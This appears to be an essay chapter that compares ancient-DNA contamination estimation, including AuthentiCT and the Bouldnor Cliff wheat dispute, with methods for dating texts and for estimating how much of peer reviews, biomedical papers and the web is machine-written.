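contDeam and similar programs use the middle of a read as well as its ends, and they treat each cytosine there as decaying independently of its neighbours. Peyrégne and Peter found that this is wrong. They took reads from several Neanderthals and a Denisovan (a member of another extinct human group), ignored the outer five bases at each end, and looked at reads with exactly two C-to-T mismatches in what remained. The two were next to each other far more often than chance would allow. Present-day DNA that had gone through the same procedure showed no such pattern. The probable cause is that some old fragments have single-stranded stretches in the middle, where several neighbouring cytosines decay together.

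Neighbouring Cs are much more likely to decay together if they share a single-stranded stretch. Suppose that 2 per cent of the interior of old fragments is single-stranded, that half the cytosines there have decayed, and that decay elsewhere is negligible. Each interior C then has a 1 per cent chance of being read as a T. If neighbouring Cs were independent, the chance that both would be read as Ts would be 1 in 10,000. But if neighbours are always in the same stretch, the chance is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1 in 200.

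AuthentiCT, Peyrégne and Peter's program, accounts for this with a hidden Markov model, which explains a series of observations by a series of hidden states, each depending only on the one before it. Here the states are parts of the original molecule, namely the overhang at the start, a double-stranded region, a single-stranded stretch in the middle, and the overhang at the end. The program moves along the read and checks only the positions where the reference has a base that can show damage. At each, it records a match, a mismatch of the kind that damage causes, or some other mismatch. Damage is common in the three single-stranded states and rare in the double-stranded one.

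Because the states are unknown, the program adds up the probabilities of every arrangement that could have produced the read. A single T in the middle of the read makes it more likely that the molecule was single-stranded there, so a second T next to it is also more likely.

The model for modern DNA is much simpler, with one mismatch rate, e, for both errors and ordinary genetic differences. A read with d mismatches and s matches therefore has probability eᵈ(1 − e)ˢ. AuthentiCT combines the two models in the mixture likelihood. It can work with about 10,000 reads, and on artificial mixtures its estimates were closer to the true share than those from contDeam or the two-ended comparison.

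Most of that improvement comes from recognising modern reads. AuthentiCT and PMDtools are about equally good at identifying clearly ancient reads, but AuthentiCT gives more weight to long reads with many intact cytosines, which are modest evidence of modern DNA. An estimate of c depends on these reads as much as on the damaged ones.

AuthentiCT drops the independence assumption but still applies one set of decay rates to all the ancient DNA in a sample, so the unevenly preserved bone remains a problem. If some of the ancient DNA has much less damage than the rest, the program may count part of it as modern. Peyrégne and Peter suggest splitting the data, for example by read length or sequencing run, and estimating c for each part. AuthentiCT's confidence interval failed to overlap that of an independent method for only two of 50 DNA preparations from 19 specimens, so the problem may not be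 very common.

### Old contaminants and missing damage

Contaminating DNA can also be old enough to have damage. Renaud and colleagues cite evidence that damage is rare in contaminants less than about a century old, which includes most contamination from modern laboratories and excavations. But a skull that collectors handled in the 1850s could carry older contamination that is damaged. Peyrégne and Peter describe a Denisovan sample in which the contaminant probably had damage, which made AuthentiCT's estimate of contamination too low.

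Geneticists can check for this if they know some positions where the contaminant differs from the specimen. They pick out the reads with the contaminant's variant and see whether those reads have C-to-T mismatches at their ends. If so, a damage-based estimate of c is probably too low. The check is easiest for Neanderthals and Denisovans. It is harder for early modern humans, because they have few such positions, and these are the specimens for which geneticists depend most on damage.

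Conversely, old DNA can show no damage, often because of how the laboratory treated it. Damage helps authenticate DNA but interferes with almost every other use, because each decayed C looks like a genetic variant that the individual never had. Many laboratories therefore treat ancient DNA with an enzyme, uracil-DNA glycosylase (UDG), that removes uracil before sequencing. This makes the sequences more accurate but removes most of the evidence of their age, so AuthentiCT can't be used on them. Porrelli and colleagues omitted the treatment for this reason. A laboratory that wants both accurate sequences and evidence of age can sequence part of the extract untreated and estimate c from that part.

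Even without UDG, damaged molecules can be missing from the data, because some of the enzymes that copy DNA for sequencing stop when they reach a uracil and leave the molecule uncopied. An auditor who didn't know which enzyme the laboratory had used could easily mistake the remaining DNA for modern DNA.

### The wheat at Bouldnor Cliff

A dispute over whether there was wheat in Britain 8,000 years ago centred on missing DNA damage. In 2015 a team led by Oliver Smith reported wheat DNA in sediment from Bouldnor Cliff, an archaeological site now under water off the Isle of Wight. The date was about 2,000 years earlier than the oldest archaeological evidence of wheat in the British Isles, and 400 years earlier than the evidence from nearby sites on the continent. The team found no wheat pollen and no sign of cultivation, so they proposed that the wheat had arrived by trade.

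They had sequenced about 72 million reads and assigned 152 of them to wheat. They took careful precautions against contamination, but 152 reads were too few for the usual damage programs, so they had no positive evidence that the wheat DNA was old. Bennett questioned the dating of the sediment and the identification of the reads as wheat. In *Response to Comment on "Sedimentary DNA from a submerged site reveals wheat"*, Smith, Momber and colleagues (2015) reported a further radiocarbon date that agreed with the first. But modern DNA can get into old sediment, so a secure date for the layer would not establish the age of the wheat DNA.

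Weiß, Dannemann and colleagues (2015) devised a test for small samples in *Contesting the presence of wheat in the British Isles 8,000 years ago*. It has four steps:

1. Calculate the rate of C-to-T mismatches at each of the first 20 bases from the 5′ end.
2. Fit the curve y = N·exp(−rate·x), where x is the position, and test whether the rate of decline is above zero. The p-value of this test summarises the damage pattern, and a low value means a clear decline.
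3. Draw 10,000 random sets of 150 reads from DNA of known age, and do the same for each set.
4. See where the 152 wheat reads fall among the 10,000 results.

The old DNA came from a potato plant collected in 1846. Only 3 per cent of the potato sets showed as little sign of damage as the wheat reads from Bouldnor Cliff, which were supposedly 8,000 years old. Of the modern wheat sets, 83 per cent showed at least as much sign of damage as the Bouldnor Cliff reads, which therefore looked like modern DNA.

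That result depended on using the potato for comparison. Weiß and colleagues repeated the test against 13 collections of reads from plant and gorilla samples about 80 to 170 years old, and it rejected the claim at the 5 per cent level in 7 cases. It didn't in the other six, mostly because the damage in those samples was too faint to detect in 150 reads. Comparison with a 7,000-year-old human skeleton from La Braña in Spain gave a much clearer result (p = 0.0014). The skeleton came from a cold, stable cave and had a C-to-T rate of about 15 per cent at the ends of its reads.

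The test also has little power at this sample size. When Weiß and colleagues tried it on known modern reads, it rejected them reliably only with more than 300 reads. With 150, modern DNA would often pass as old. A pass is therefore almost no evidence of age, but a rejection is still valid, and the wheat reads did fail when compared with the potato.

They failed only narrowly, though. According to the reviewers' comments and the replies published in Pickrell's decision letter on *Contesting the presence of wheat in the British Isles 8,000 years ago*, a different alignment program could place only 108 of the 152 reads, and the p-value for the comparison with the potato rose to 0.08. Weiß and colleagues attributed this to the loss of reads, and random sets of 108 reads from the original 152 did miss significance about half the time. The result against La Braña held with either program.

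### Should the wheat have had any damage?

The original team's main reply was that 8,000-year-old DNA from a cold seabed should have hardly any damage. In *Thermal age, cytosine deamination and the veracity of 8,000 year old wheat*, Kistler, Smith and colleagues (2015) compared 148 ancient datasets and found more decay in samples from warmer places. The sediment had stayed at 4 °C. Based on DNA from similarly cold sites, they expected about 4 per cent of the cytosines in overhangs to have decayed. If overhangs average three bases and a quarter of those are cytosines, the 152 reads contain about 114 exposed cytosines, of which only four or five should have changed. The wheat reads already had 54 mismatches of all kinds within ten bases of their ends, so a few more would be impossible to spot.

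The 4 per cent may be too low. The formula from the team's 2017 paper gives about 8 per cent after 8,000 years if we use the average decay rate they reported for cold sites, 1.08 × 10⁻⁵ a year. But that is still only nine or ten changes, so the argument still holds.

They also ran the test of Weiß and colleagues on all 148 datasets, using each in turn as the standard for the others. The test often rejected DNA that was certainly old, including that of a 20,000-year-old mammoth, and it tended to reject samples from cold places when the standard came from a warm one. A wrong clean reference value causes the same problem in the two-reference formula. The test can show that the wheat has less damage than an old potato or the La Braña skeleton, but it can't show that the wheat is modern unless 8,000-year-old wheat from that seabed should have as much damage as those samples.

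Their last objection was that the enzyme in their sequencing kit could not copy past uracil, so the 5′ end was the wrong place to look for damage. Checking for G-to-A mismatches at the 3′ end would have been a fairer test, though they expected little or no signal there either.

These are good reasons to doubt that the missing damage proves the wheat modern. However, Kistler and colleagues went further and concluded that their data met the criteria for authentic ancient DNA to an extremely stringent level. This doesn't follow, because if old and modern wheat would both show almost no damage, the absence of damage is about equally probable either way and can't be used to tell them apart. Their positive evidence was the median fragment length, which was about 115 bases, compared with the 134 predicted by a model of decay at 4 °C. Two years later, several of the same researchers found that length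 doesn't track age in ancient DNA. The chemistry of the DNA therefore gives no real support for the wheat being old, and a claim so far out of line with the archaeology needs either that support or pollen or grain from the same layer.

Later work mostly supports the team on temperature. The 2017 study by Kistler and colleagues found that cytosine decay follows thermal age, which is the age a sample would have if it had reached the same state at a constant reference temperature. *Protein sequences bound to mineral surfaces persist into deep time* uses 10 °C as the reference, and on that scale 700,000-year-old DNA from the far north has a thermal age of only about 80,000 years. But in the 148 datasets behind the reply, age and temperature together explained only 28 per cent of the variation in nuclear DNA damage, so a prediction for one patch of seabed could be far from the true value.

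In the herbarium study, Porrelli and colleagues analysed 456 specimens of barley and rice and found more damage in those from warmer places, but it is unclear whether heat was the cause. The rice came mostly from the tropics and the barley from cooler or drier regions, and within either crop, damage was not linked to temperature. Something else about the tropical specimens, such as oven drying, could explain the difference. Damage at the first base averaged about 1 per cent in barley and 2 per cent in rice, which would be too low to detect in 152 reads.

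Pooling reads from different species can help with such small numbers. *MetaDamage tool* describes a program that looks for damage across all the organisms in a sediment sample at once. Pooling could show whether DNA from a site like Bouldnor Cliff has measurable damage, and so whether a lack of damage in the wheat reads would be evidence that they are modern. It couldn't authenticate the wheat by itself, because 152 modern reads would not noticeably change an average over millions of old ones.

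## Looking for marks of age in text

An auditor who wants to show that a document dates from 1850, or from before language models became common, would like a mark of age comparable to DNA damage. Text doesn't decay, since a copy of a sentence is identical to the original. But printing habits, language and libraries' collections change over time, and each of these changes leaves traces an auditor might use.

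| | What produces it | Does it arise without intention? | Can someone forge it? | Does cleaning erase it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA damage | Chemical decay after death | Yes | Rare in contaminants under a century old | Yes |
| Scanning errors | Software that misreads old type | Yes, but at the time of scanning | Yes, by swapping letters | Yes |
| Period spelling and vocabulary | Language change and spelling reforms | Mostly | Yes, with a current language model | Spelling yes, vocabulary mostly no |
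| Dated copies | Libraries and web crawlers | Yes, through routine collecting | Difficult if an independent archive holds the copy | No, if the text stays linked to its record |

### The long s

Eighteenth-century printers used a long s (ſ) in most positions except the end of a word. Optical character recognition (OCR), the software that turns page images into text, often mistakes it for the similar-looking f, so "best" becomes "beft". Zimmer (2011), in *Finding the long s*, reported a historian's discovery that these errors trace the letter's decline in Google's collection of scanned books. Words such as "papist" seemed strangely rare in the early books because the software had recorded them as "papift".

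The long s is common enough to be a strong signal. Péter (2026), in *Updated ECCO TCP and EVANS TCP*, reports that it occurs in 13.2 per cent of the words in a large set of hand-typed eighteenth-century texts. If those words were spread evenly, a 20-word sentence would have about a 6 per cent chance of containing none, and a 100-word passage less than one chance in a million. Many ancient DNA reads, by contrast, show no damage. With the long s, an auditor could check a scanned book page by page and would notice an introduction from 1985 at the front of a novel from 1760.

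But the long s reflects a printing fashion that printers ended on purpose. According to Live Science, the French printer François-Ambroise Didot dropped it around 1782, the English publisher John Bell soon followed, and English printers in general gave it up rather abruptly around 1800. A scholar cited by hellog (2017), a blog on the history of English, notes that antiquarians use the letter to place undated books before or after 1800. It can't distinguish a book printed in 1850 from one printed in 2020.

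The errors also depend on the software. *Where were "should", "shall", and "must" in the 18th Century?* (2014) quotes Google's explanation that its OCR had improved since 2009 and now made the mistake less often. This mark of age became less common in the data, although the books were the same. A forger could add it back by changing some of the s's to f's.

### Period spelling and vocabulary

Wording also changes over time, and the change is mostly unplanned. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, trained a classifier on 66,000 passages from the 1700s to the 2020s to estimate when a passage was published. On unseen passages from 1831 to 1930, its error averaged about 17 years, on a measure that also penalises vague estimates. The clues can be as subtle as a medical textbook of 1888 giving the "real cause" of blood flow where a modern language model wrote "primary driver",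 a phrase that was rare before 1960. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, removed the dates from transcripts of companies' calls with investors, and a language model's guesses at the year still correlated at 0.79 with the true year.

This works only if nobody is imitating the period. Underwood and colleagues built their classifier to test imitations. They asked language models to write as someone would have in a given year, then compared the classifier's estimates for these imitations with its estimates for real passages of the same date and length. A score of 100 means the two sets of estimates are indistinguishable. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.3. The much older GPT-4.1 scored 65.8, but training it further on only 340 examples raised its score to 98.9.

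Underwood and colleagues also trained a separate classifier to tell real historical prose from machine imitations, and it was harder to fool. GPT-6 Astra scored 23.7 on it, but the retrained GPT-4.1 scored 88.4. The researchers advise against giving this measure much weight because retraining improves it so easily. Period style is therefore poor evidence of age whenever someone has a motive to fake it.

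Vocabulary is more useful for showing that a text is too recent. A document that mentions the Gestapo can't be from 1905. No word can show that a text is old enough, though, because later writers can use old words too. Watermarks and membership scores also identify the contaminant rather than the authentic text.

Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, used modern words and dates to find and remove later texts from a corpus of 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918. Some matches did not indicate a later text. "Stalin" was a surname in the press of 1914, and the Polish words for "tank" and "aeroplane" were in use by 1918. OCR had changed the year 1289 in an encyclopedia to 1989, and a genuine document of 1908 described a loan that ran until 1968. After corrections for these cases, the filter reduced the number of documents containing "hitler" from 331 to zero. A later text that avoids modern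 words and dates would still pass the filter.

Spelling was less reliable. Polish rules of 1918 made the ending *-cja* standard in place of *-cya*, and documents that Kocur confirmed as later used *-cja* in 88 to 100 per cent of cases, but so did many older ones. In Lwów, one newspaper of the period used it 98 per cent of the time and another 5 per cent. Kocur therefore counted the spelling only as support for other evidence. A modern edition of a nineteenth-century novel can also lose this mark of age if the publisher updates the spelling.

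### Language models trained only on old text

Models trained only on old text are a good test of these filters. The developers remove whatever later text they can find, train a model on the rest, and ask it about later events. If it can describe them accurately, the filters missed something.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe Talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Later text can get into such a corpus through misdated modern documents, or through new introductions and footnotes in old books. To catch it, they built a classifier that looks for anachronisms in short runs of words and judges each document as a whole. A whole document is probably too large a unit for catching introductions and footnotes. Two new pages in a 400-page novel are half a per cent of the text, and a document-level filter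 has to accept or reject the entire book.

The filter missed some later text. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters clearly contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, and his New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version also contains some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. In a published example, Talkie gives Roosevelt's time in office as 1933 to 1937, the dates of his first term, so some of the leaked text may come from the mid-1930s. The developers had not published the corpus when *Introducing talkie* (Willison, 2026) described the release, so outsiders couldn't trace the leaked text.

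Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, went further in tracing leaks. Their model, TypewriterLM, came out in June 2026. It has 7.24 billion parameters and a corpus of 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, almost 98 per cent of it from books in Harvard's libraries. They found several sources of later text:

- ownership stamps, catalogue numbers and notes about donors, which libraries had added to the books;
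- web addresses and fragments of web-page code from the processing of the files;
- publishers' and editors' details, such as prices, addresses and credits.

They wrote rules to remove each kind. They also limited the answers in the examples that taught the model to answer questions to words from a historical passage and a short list of function words such as "the". Otherwise, a modern model's phrasing could have come in through those examples.

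To check the result, Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines for 1700 to 2025. They first measured how surprising the model found a description of each event, in bits per byte:

surprise = L / (B · ln 2),

where L is the loss on the description and B is its length in bytes (roughly, characters). The average was 1.24 for events up to 1913 and 1.60 for later ones. A modern model, Llama 3.1, showed no such rise, which suggests that the 1913 cutoff mostly held.

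However, an average is not sensitive enough to rule out small leaks. If 1 per cent of the later events had leaked and become as unsurprising as the earlier ones, the later average would fall only from 1.604 to 1.600. Luo and colleagues therefore also tested recall, asking the model to explain and date each of the 1,744 events that a modern model had answered correctly. Under their strict rule, an answer counted only if it gave the right year and some correct information that was not in the question.

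| Model | Events before the cutoff recalled | Events after the cutoff recalled |
|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM (best version on the strict rule) | 6.2% of 576 | 0.1% of 1,168 |
| Talkie-1930 (chat version) | 34.5% of 719 | 0.0% of 1,025 |

The low recall in the right-hand column is only weak evidence against leakage, because TypewriterLM also failed to recall almost 94 per cent of the events it was supposed to know. The two-reference formula gives a rough correction if we assume that the model recalls 6.2 per cent of the events covered in its corpus and none of the others. The 0.1 per cent is one event out of 1,168. Dividing 1/1,168 by 0.062 gives about 1.4 per cent, so the corpus may have covered about 16 of the later events. With only one event recalled, the 95 per cent interval runs from almost zero to about 8 per cent. The true figure is probably higher than 1.4 per cent, because leaked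 documents would mention most later events less often than the corpus mentions earlier ones. The estimate is also a share of events, which is a poor guide to the share of documents.

The result for Talkie is a clearer warning that the test can miss leaks. The test found no strict leaks, although Talkie's developers had reported that the model contained information about events after 1930, and Luo and colleagues had obtained a correct answer about the New Deal from it in an earlier run. Under a looser rule that didn't require the year, the test found leaks for 0.9 per cent of the later events.

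### Repairing scans and removing damage

Developers have a strong reason to repair scanned text. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computing, training on ordinary OCR text was only 30 per cent as efficient as training on human transcriptions of the same material. Simple automatic cleaning raised that to about 70 per cent. Geneticists face a similar choice with UDG, the enzyme that removes damaged bases and, with them, most of the evidence of age.

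Better transcription software has the same effect on text. *Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues, 2026) compared a specialised OCR model with a vision-language model, a general model that takes images as well as text. On eighteenth-century print, the vision-language model got 0.60 per cent of characters wrong, against 1.05 per cent for the specialised one, but it sometimes modernised the spelling, turning "Antient" into "Ancient" and "imploy" into "employ". An auditor who chose software by error rate alone would pick the one that removes more period spelling.

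It doesn't remove the old spellings consistently, either. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) found that a vision-language model corrected some misspellings in historical Uruguayan documents and left others unchanged. The number of old forms that survive therefore depends partly on the software, so that number is hard to use as a measure of age.

Unlike UDG, which removes evidence but can't add modern DNA, transcription models can add modern text. Levine and colleagues found that they inserted modern facts into the corpus. Even a plausible substitution can change the meaning. The model that Vesalainen and colleagues tested replaced "rigorously enforced" with "merely enforced".

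Models can add false marks of age too. Levchenko (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR*, tested 12 models on 1,029 pages of Russian books from the second half of the eighteenth century. GPT-4o inserted obsolete letters in 59 per cent of the files, although Peter the Great's reforms had removed those letters from this kind of print. An auditor who dated the books by the letters in these files would date them too early.

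A laboratory leaves part of an extract untreated, but an auditor can keep all of the original text, because text is easy to copy. Péter and his team replaced almost 99 per cent of the long s forms in the eighteenth-century texts and published both versions. Keeping the original also lets others find mistakes in the repair. On some platforms, replacing every long s had turned words like "first" into "sirst", because the typists had sometimes entered a long s where the book had an f.

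The audit should come before the cleaning. Kocur's software dropped lines with too few alphabetic words as it downloaded each document, to remove tables and bad scans. Those were only 10 per cent of the lines, but they contained 47 per cent of the four-digit numbers between 1919 and 2029. Many of those numbers were probably prices or misreadings, but some could have been dates that revealed a later document, and they were removed before the audit.

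### What an archive date can establish

Wording can show the earliest date a text could have been written, and a dated copy can show the latest. If a library acquired a book in 1905, its text existed by then, however modern it sounds. Someone with a language model can imitate prose from 1905 but can't go back and put a copy in the library. Better imitations don't weaken this evidence because it is outside the text.

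Like DNA damage, dated copies also accumulate without anyone planning to use them for authentication, since libraries and web crawlers collect material for other reasons. But damage is part of the DNA molecule, whereas a text file copied out of an archive has nothing attached to show where it came from. For example, the library stamps that Luo and colleagues removed are contamination for a model of 1913 but useful evidence for an auditor. It's best to strip them from the training text and keep them in a separate record, along with the archive's identifier for the copy.

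The date must also be that of the text itself, rather than of its series or the original work it translates. Luo and colleagues traced a leak about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 to a series on American mineral resources. The catalogue listed the series under 1882, the year it began, so later volumes passed the date filter. Information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 had reached an earlier version of their model, apparently through the journal of the US House of Representatives, which began in 1789. In the Polish corpus, one library had classified translations by the period of the original work, so 11 volumes of Proust in a translation from the late 1930s got through. Kocur estimates that later text remaining from that library makes up between 0.04 and 0.38 per cent of the whole corpus.

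An archive date for a page image doesn't cover a transcription that a vision-language model made from it later. For a web page, the relevant date is when an archive captured it, because a live page that carries the date 2015 could have been rewritten in 2024.

Capture dates are especially useful for detecting synthetic text, because a copy captured before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 can't contain ChatGPT's output. It could still contain output from earlier models, such as GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020), or from machine translation and template-filling programs. But the study of archived websites found almost no AI text from before ChatGPT, so a collection captured before late 2022 should make a good clean reference group. A statement that a text was "written before late 2022" is much less reliable, since it may rest on a date the author typed. The lack of an early copy doesn't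 suggest that a machine wrote the text, because people have kept writing since 2022.

Sarkar and Vafa point out that the choice of documents can leak later knowledge into a corpus, even when the dates are correct. For example, a corpus of old financial news might cover only companies that still exist today. Every article may predate the cutoff, but a model trained on them could learn which kinds of company survived.

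An early publication date is a disadvantage for benchmarks. A test question that has been public since 2019 is very probably human-written, but most current models could have been trained on it.

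## Estimating how much of a corpus is machine-written

An auditor can estimate how much of a newer corpus is machine-written with the same calculation that geneticists use to estimate contamination in ancient bones. The calculation needs a clean reference group and a contaminated one. Text archived before late 2022 makes a good clean group, and the auditor can create the contaminated group by asking a language model to write. The two groups can be told apart by their word frequencies, because language models use some words far more often than people do.

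Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, developed the method on peer reviews, the assessments that researchers write of each other's papers. In reviews for the 2024 edition of ICLR, a large AI conference, a sentence was about 35 times as likely as before to contain "meticulous" and 11 times as likely to contain "intricate". Their method has five steps:

1. Collect text from before chatbots. They used about 40,000 ICLR reviews from 2018 to 2022.
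2. Have a language model write comparable text. They gave it papers and the conference's instructions to reviewers.
3. For each adjective, count the fraction of human sentences and the fraction of machine sentences that contain it. They left out technical terms, which depend on the topic.
4. Calculate the probability of each sentence in the new corpus if a person wrote it. This is the product of the human frequencies of the adjectives it contains and, for every adjective it lacks, one minus the human frequency. Do the same with the machine frequencies.
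5. Put both probabilities into the mixture likelihood, and find the c that makes the new corpus most probable.

Suppose that "intricate" occurs in 0.1 per cent of human sentences and 1 per cent of machine ones, and "novel" in 3 per cent of human and 2 per cent of machine sentences. A machine is then about 10 times as likely as a human to write a sentence with "intricate" but not "novel" [(0.01 × 0.98)/(0.001 × 0.97) ≈ 10]. Most sentences contain neither word, and these are almost equally probable from a machine or a human.

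Step 4 treats the adjectives in a sentence as independent, which they aren't. A writer who has just used "intricate" is probably more likely to use "pivotal". The DNA program contDeam makes a similar simplification by treating neighbouring cytosines as decaying independently.

### Why a share is easier to estimate than the origin of one text

If a word appears in 1 per cent of human sentences and 6 per cent of machine sentences, and machines wrote 10 per cent of the sentences in a corpus, a sentence with the word has only a 40 per cent chance of being machine-written. A sentence without it still has a chance of almost 10 per cent. Neither probability is high enough to justify accusing an author. But in 100,000 sentences the word should appear about 1,500 times, give or take 75, and the two-reference formula converts that range into a c between 8.5 and 11.5 per cent. This estimate doesn't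 require identifying the machine-written sentences, and using hundreds of words makes it more precise.

More text doesn't make up for wrong reference frequencies, though.

To test the method, Liang and colleagues mixed human and machine reviews, with a known machine share of up to 25 per cent. The estimates were within 1.8 percentage points of the truth for ICLR and for NeurIPS, another large AI conference, and within 2.4 points for CoRL, a smaller robotics conference. A classifier trained on the same data was off by up to 6.2 points on ICLR and 11.2 on the other conferences. Correcting the classifier's count for its known error rates may reduce these errors. Correction couldn't help three published detectors in Liang's dissertation, which gave almost the same estimate whatever the true share was, so their f₀ and f₁ must be nearly equal.

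These tests check the statistics more than whether the machine text is realistic. Real reviewers use models and prompts that outsiders can't see. Changing the prompt made little difference in Liang and colleagues' tests, but later results on different models are less reassuring.

### Results for reviews and papers

Two later studies applied the estimator to PubMed Central, a free collection of biomedical papers. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists*, analysed over two million papers from 2021 to 2024. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, extended the series to 2025.

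| Text | Estimated c before ChatGPT | Later estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews for ICLR | 1.6% | 10.6% (2024 edition) | Liang and colleagues |
| Reviews for NeurIPS | 1.9% | 9.1% (2023 edition) | Liang and colleagues |
| Reviews for CoRL | 2.4% | 6.5% (2023 edition) | Liang and colleagues |
| Biomedical papers, non-English-speaking countries | 3.8% | 19.3% (2024) | Liu and colleagues |
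| Biomedical papers, English-speaking countries | 5.7% | 17.1% (2024) | Liu and colleagues |
| Biomedical papers, all countries | 4.6% | 19% (2025) | Zheng and colleagues |

Liang and colleagues found an even higher share, 16.9 per cent, in the 2023 reviews for EMNLP, a language-processing conference, but no significant rise in reviews for 15 journals of the Nature group.

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, ran the estimator on each review separately and counted those with an estimated machine share above 15 per cent. In the latest ICLR edition they studied, 27 per cent of reviews and 3 per cent of papers exceeded that threshold. These are shares of documents, so they aren't comparable with the 10.6 per cent in the table, which is a share of sentences. The estimator also loses much of its advantage when run on one review at a time, because a review has a few dozen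 sentences at most and some reviews will exceed the threshold by chance.

### The 2021 placebo

Wu and Yao (2026), in *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, investigated why the estimates for papers from before ChatGPT weren't close to zero, as they should have been. They took journal abstracts from 2020, had GPT-4o-mini condense each one to an outline and write a new abstract from the outline, and used the original and rewritten abstracts as reference groups. As a placebo test, they then ran the estimator on papers from 2021, hardly any of which can have had help from a language model. They sorted these papers into 234 groups, one for each combination of 18 countries or regions and 13 fields.

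With a single pooled reference group, the false share averaged 4.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points across the groups. It was close to zero for Russia and 9 per cent for the United States. By field, it ranged from under 1 per cent in mathematics and physics to 17 per cent in economics and management, and in the arts, humanities and education. The pattern disappeared when Wu and Yao shuffled the papers between groups at random, so the differences reflect real habits of style, and American economists' style apparently resembled GPT-4o-mini's a little before the model existed.

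When each country and field had its own reference group, the average hardly changed but the standard deviation fell to 1.6 points. Geneticists face the same problem when a Neanderthal comes from a population that has not been sampled.

For papers from 2025, the pooled reference group gave higher estimates than the local groups for the United States and Britain, and lower ones for Russia, Brazil and Japan. In the table, papers from English-speaking countries likewise started from a higher false share. The detectors of 2023 had the opposite bias and misclassified non-native writers' text as machine-written. An auditor therefore has to run a method on old text from each group to find out which group it disadvantages.

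Local reference groups correct comparisons between groups but leave an average false share of 4 or 5 per cent. Wu and Yao attribute this to human wording that happens to overlap with the machine's, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the human frequencies in the formula already allow for people using those words. Simplifications such as treating words as independent are a likelier cause. Wu and Yao also used each word's share of all words, although the likelihood requires the share of sentences that contain it, and this mismatch may add to the error.

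Whatever causes the false share, an auditor can measure it on old text and correct for it. If the estimator gives 5 per cent on old papers and 100 per cent on pure machine text, an estimate of 19 per cent becomes (0.19 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.05), or about 15 per cent.

### A lower limit from excess vocabulary

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) needed no machine-written reference text for their estimate in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*. They borrowed the idea from studies of the COVID pandemic that compared actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years. Using 15 million biomedical abstracts, they extended each word's trend from 2021 and 2022 in a straight line to 2024 and compared the result with the word's actual frequency. "Delves" was 28 times as common as projected. The share of abstracts containing "potential"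 was 5.2 percentage points higher than projected, which suggests that language models had processed at least 5.2 per cent of that year's abstracts.

The real share must be higher, because many machine-edited abstracts don't contain "potential". To raise the lower limit, Kobak and colleagues counted abstracts with at least one of 291 rarer words, and found that their share was 13.6 percentage points higher than projected. Ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights", gave 13.4 points. The two sets share no words, so the agreement is reassuring. The average, 13.5 per cent, is their lower limit for 2024.

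The method picks up any sudden change in vocabulary, so the choice of words matters. In 2021, four words, including "covid" and "pandemic", produced an excess of 6.9 points because of a new subject, not machine writing. The excess words of the pandemic were almost all related to content, while 379 of the 454 excess words in 2024 were style words, mostly verbs and adjectives that could appear in a paper on any subject.

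Subtracting the projection from the actual frequency gives a weaker limit than the data allow. In the two-reference formula, the projection supplies f₀, while f₁, the frequency in machine-edited text, is unknown. But f₁ can't be more than 1, so

c ≥ (f − f₀) / (1 − f₀).

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, give the example of the word "these", which appeared in 50 per cent of abstracts in December 2025, against a projected 33 per cent. The difference is 17 percentage points, but the formula divides this by the 67 per cent of abstracts projected not to contain the word, which gives an estimate that at least 25 per cent of abstracts were LLM-assisted.

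They then used the limit to estimate the true share. If a set of words is so large that nearly every machine-edited paper contains at least one of them, f₁ is close to 1 and the limit is close to the true share. They tried sets of different sizes, excluded those with large standard errors, and kept the one with the highest limit. This gave an estimate of 68 per cent of abstracts and 89 per cent of full papers in December 2025. Surveys make these high figures plausible. In one from mid-2025, over 70 per cent of respondents used language models for help with writing.

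For 2025 as a whole, Holzwarth and colleagues' estimate for full papers was 77 per cent, while Zheng and colleagues' estimate for biomedical papers was 19 per cent. Both can be right, because Holzwarth and colleagues count a paper if a model worked on any part of it, while Zheng and colleagues average the machine-written fraction of each paper. If a machine wrote a quarter of the text in 77 per cent of papers and none in the rest, the average would be about 19 per cent.

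The higher estimates, however, are sensitive to small errors in the projected human rate, because a word set that appears in nearly every machine-edited paper also appears in most human ones. With one set in the study, 95 per cent of papers in 2025 contained a marker word, and the published estimate of 68 per cent implies a projected human rate of about 84 per cent. If the true human rate had risen to 88 per cent, the estimate would be 0.07/0.12, or 58 per cent. Holzwarth and colleagues recovered the true share to within 2 percentage points in a simulation, but the simulation kept human vocabulary constant.

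### How much of the web is machine-written

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) made the latest large measurement in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, using a sample of 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that repeatedly collects pages from across the web. In August 2026, about 24 per cent of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text (95 per cent interval 22.9 to 24.4). The share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 over the previous two years.

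| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI-generated or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com sites | 29.5% |
| .edu and .gov sites | about 6% |
| The most widely linked sites | 11.6% |
| The least widely linked sites | 27.5% |

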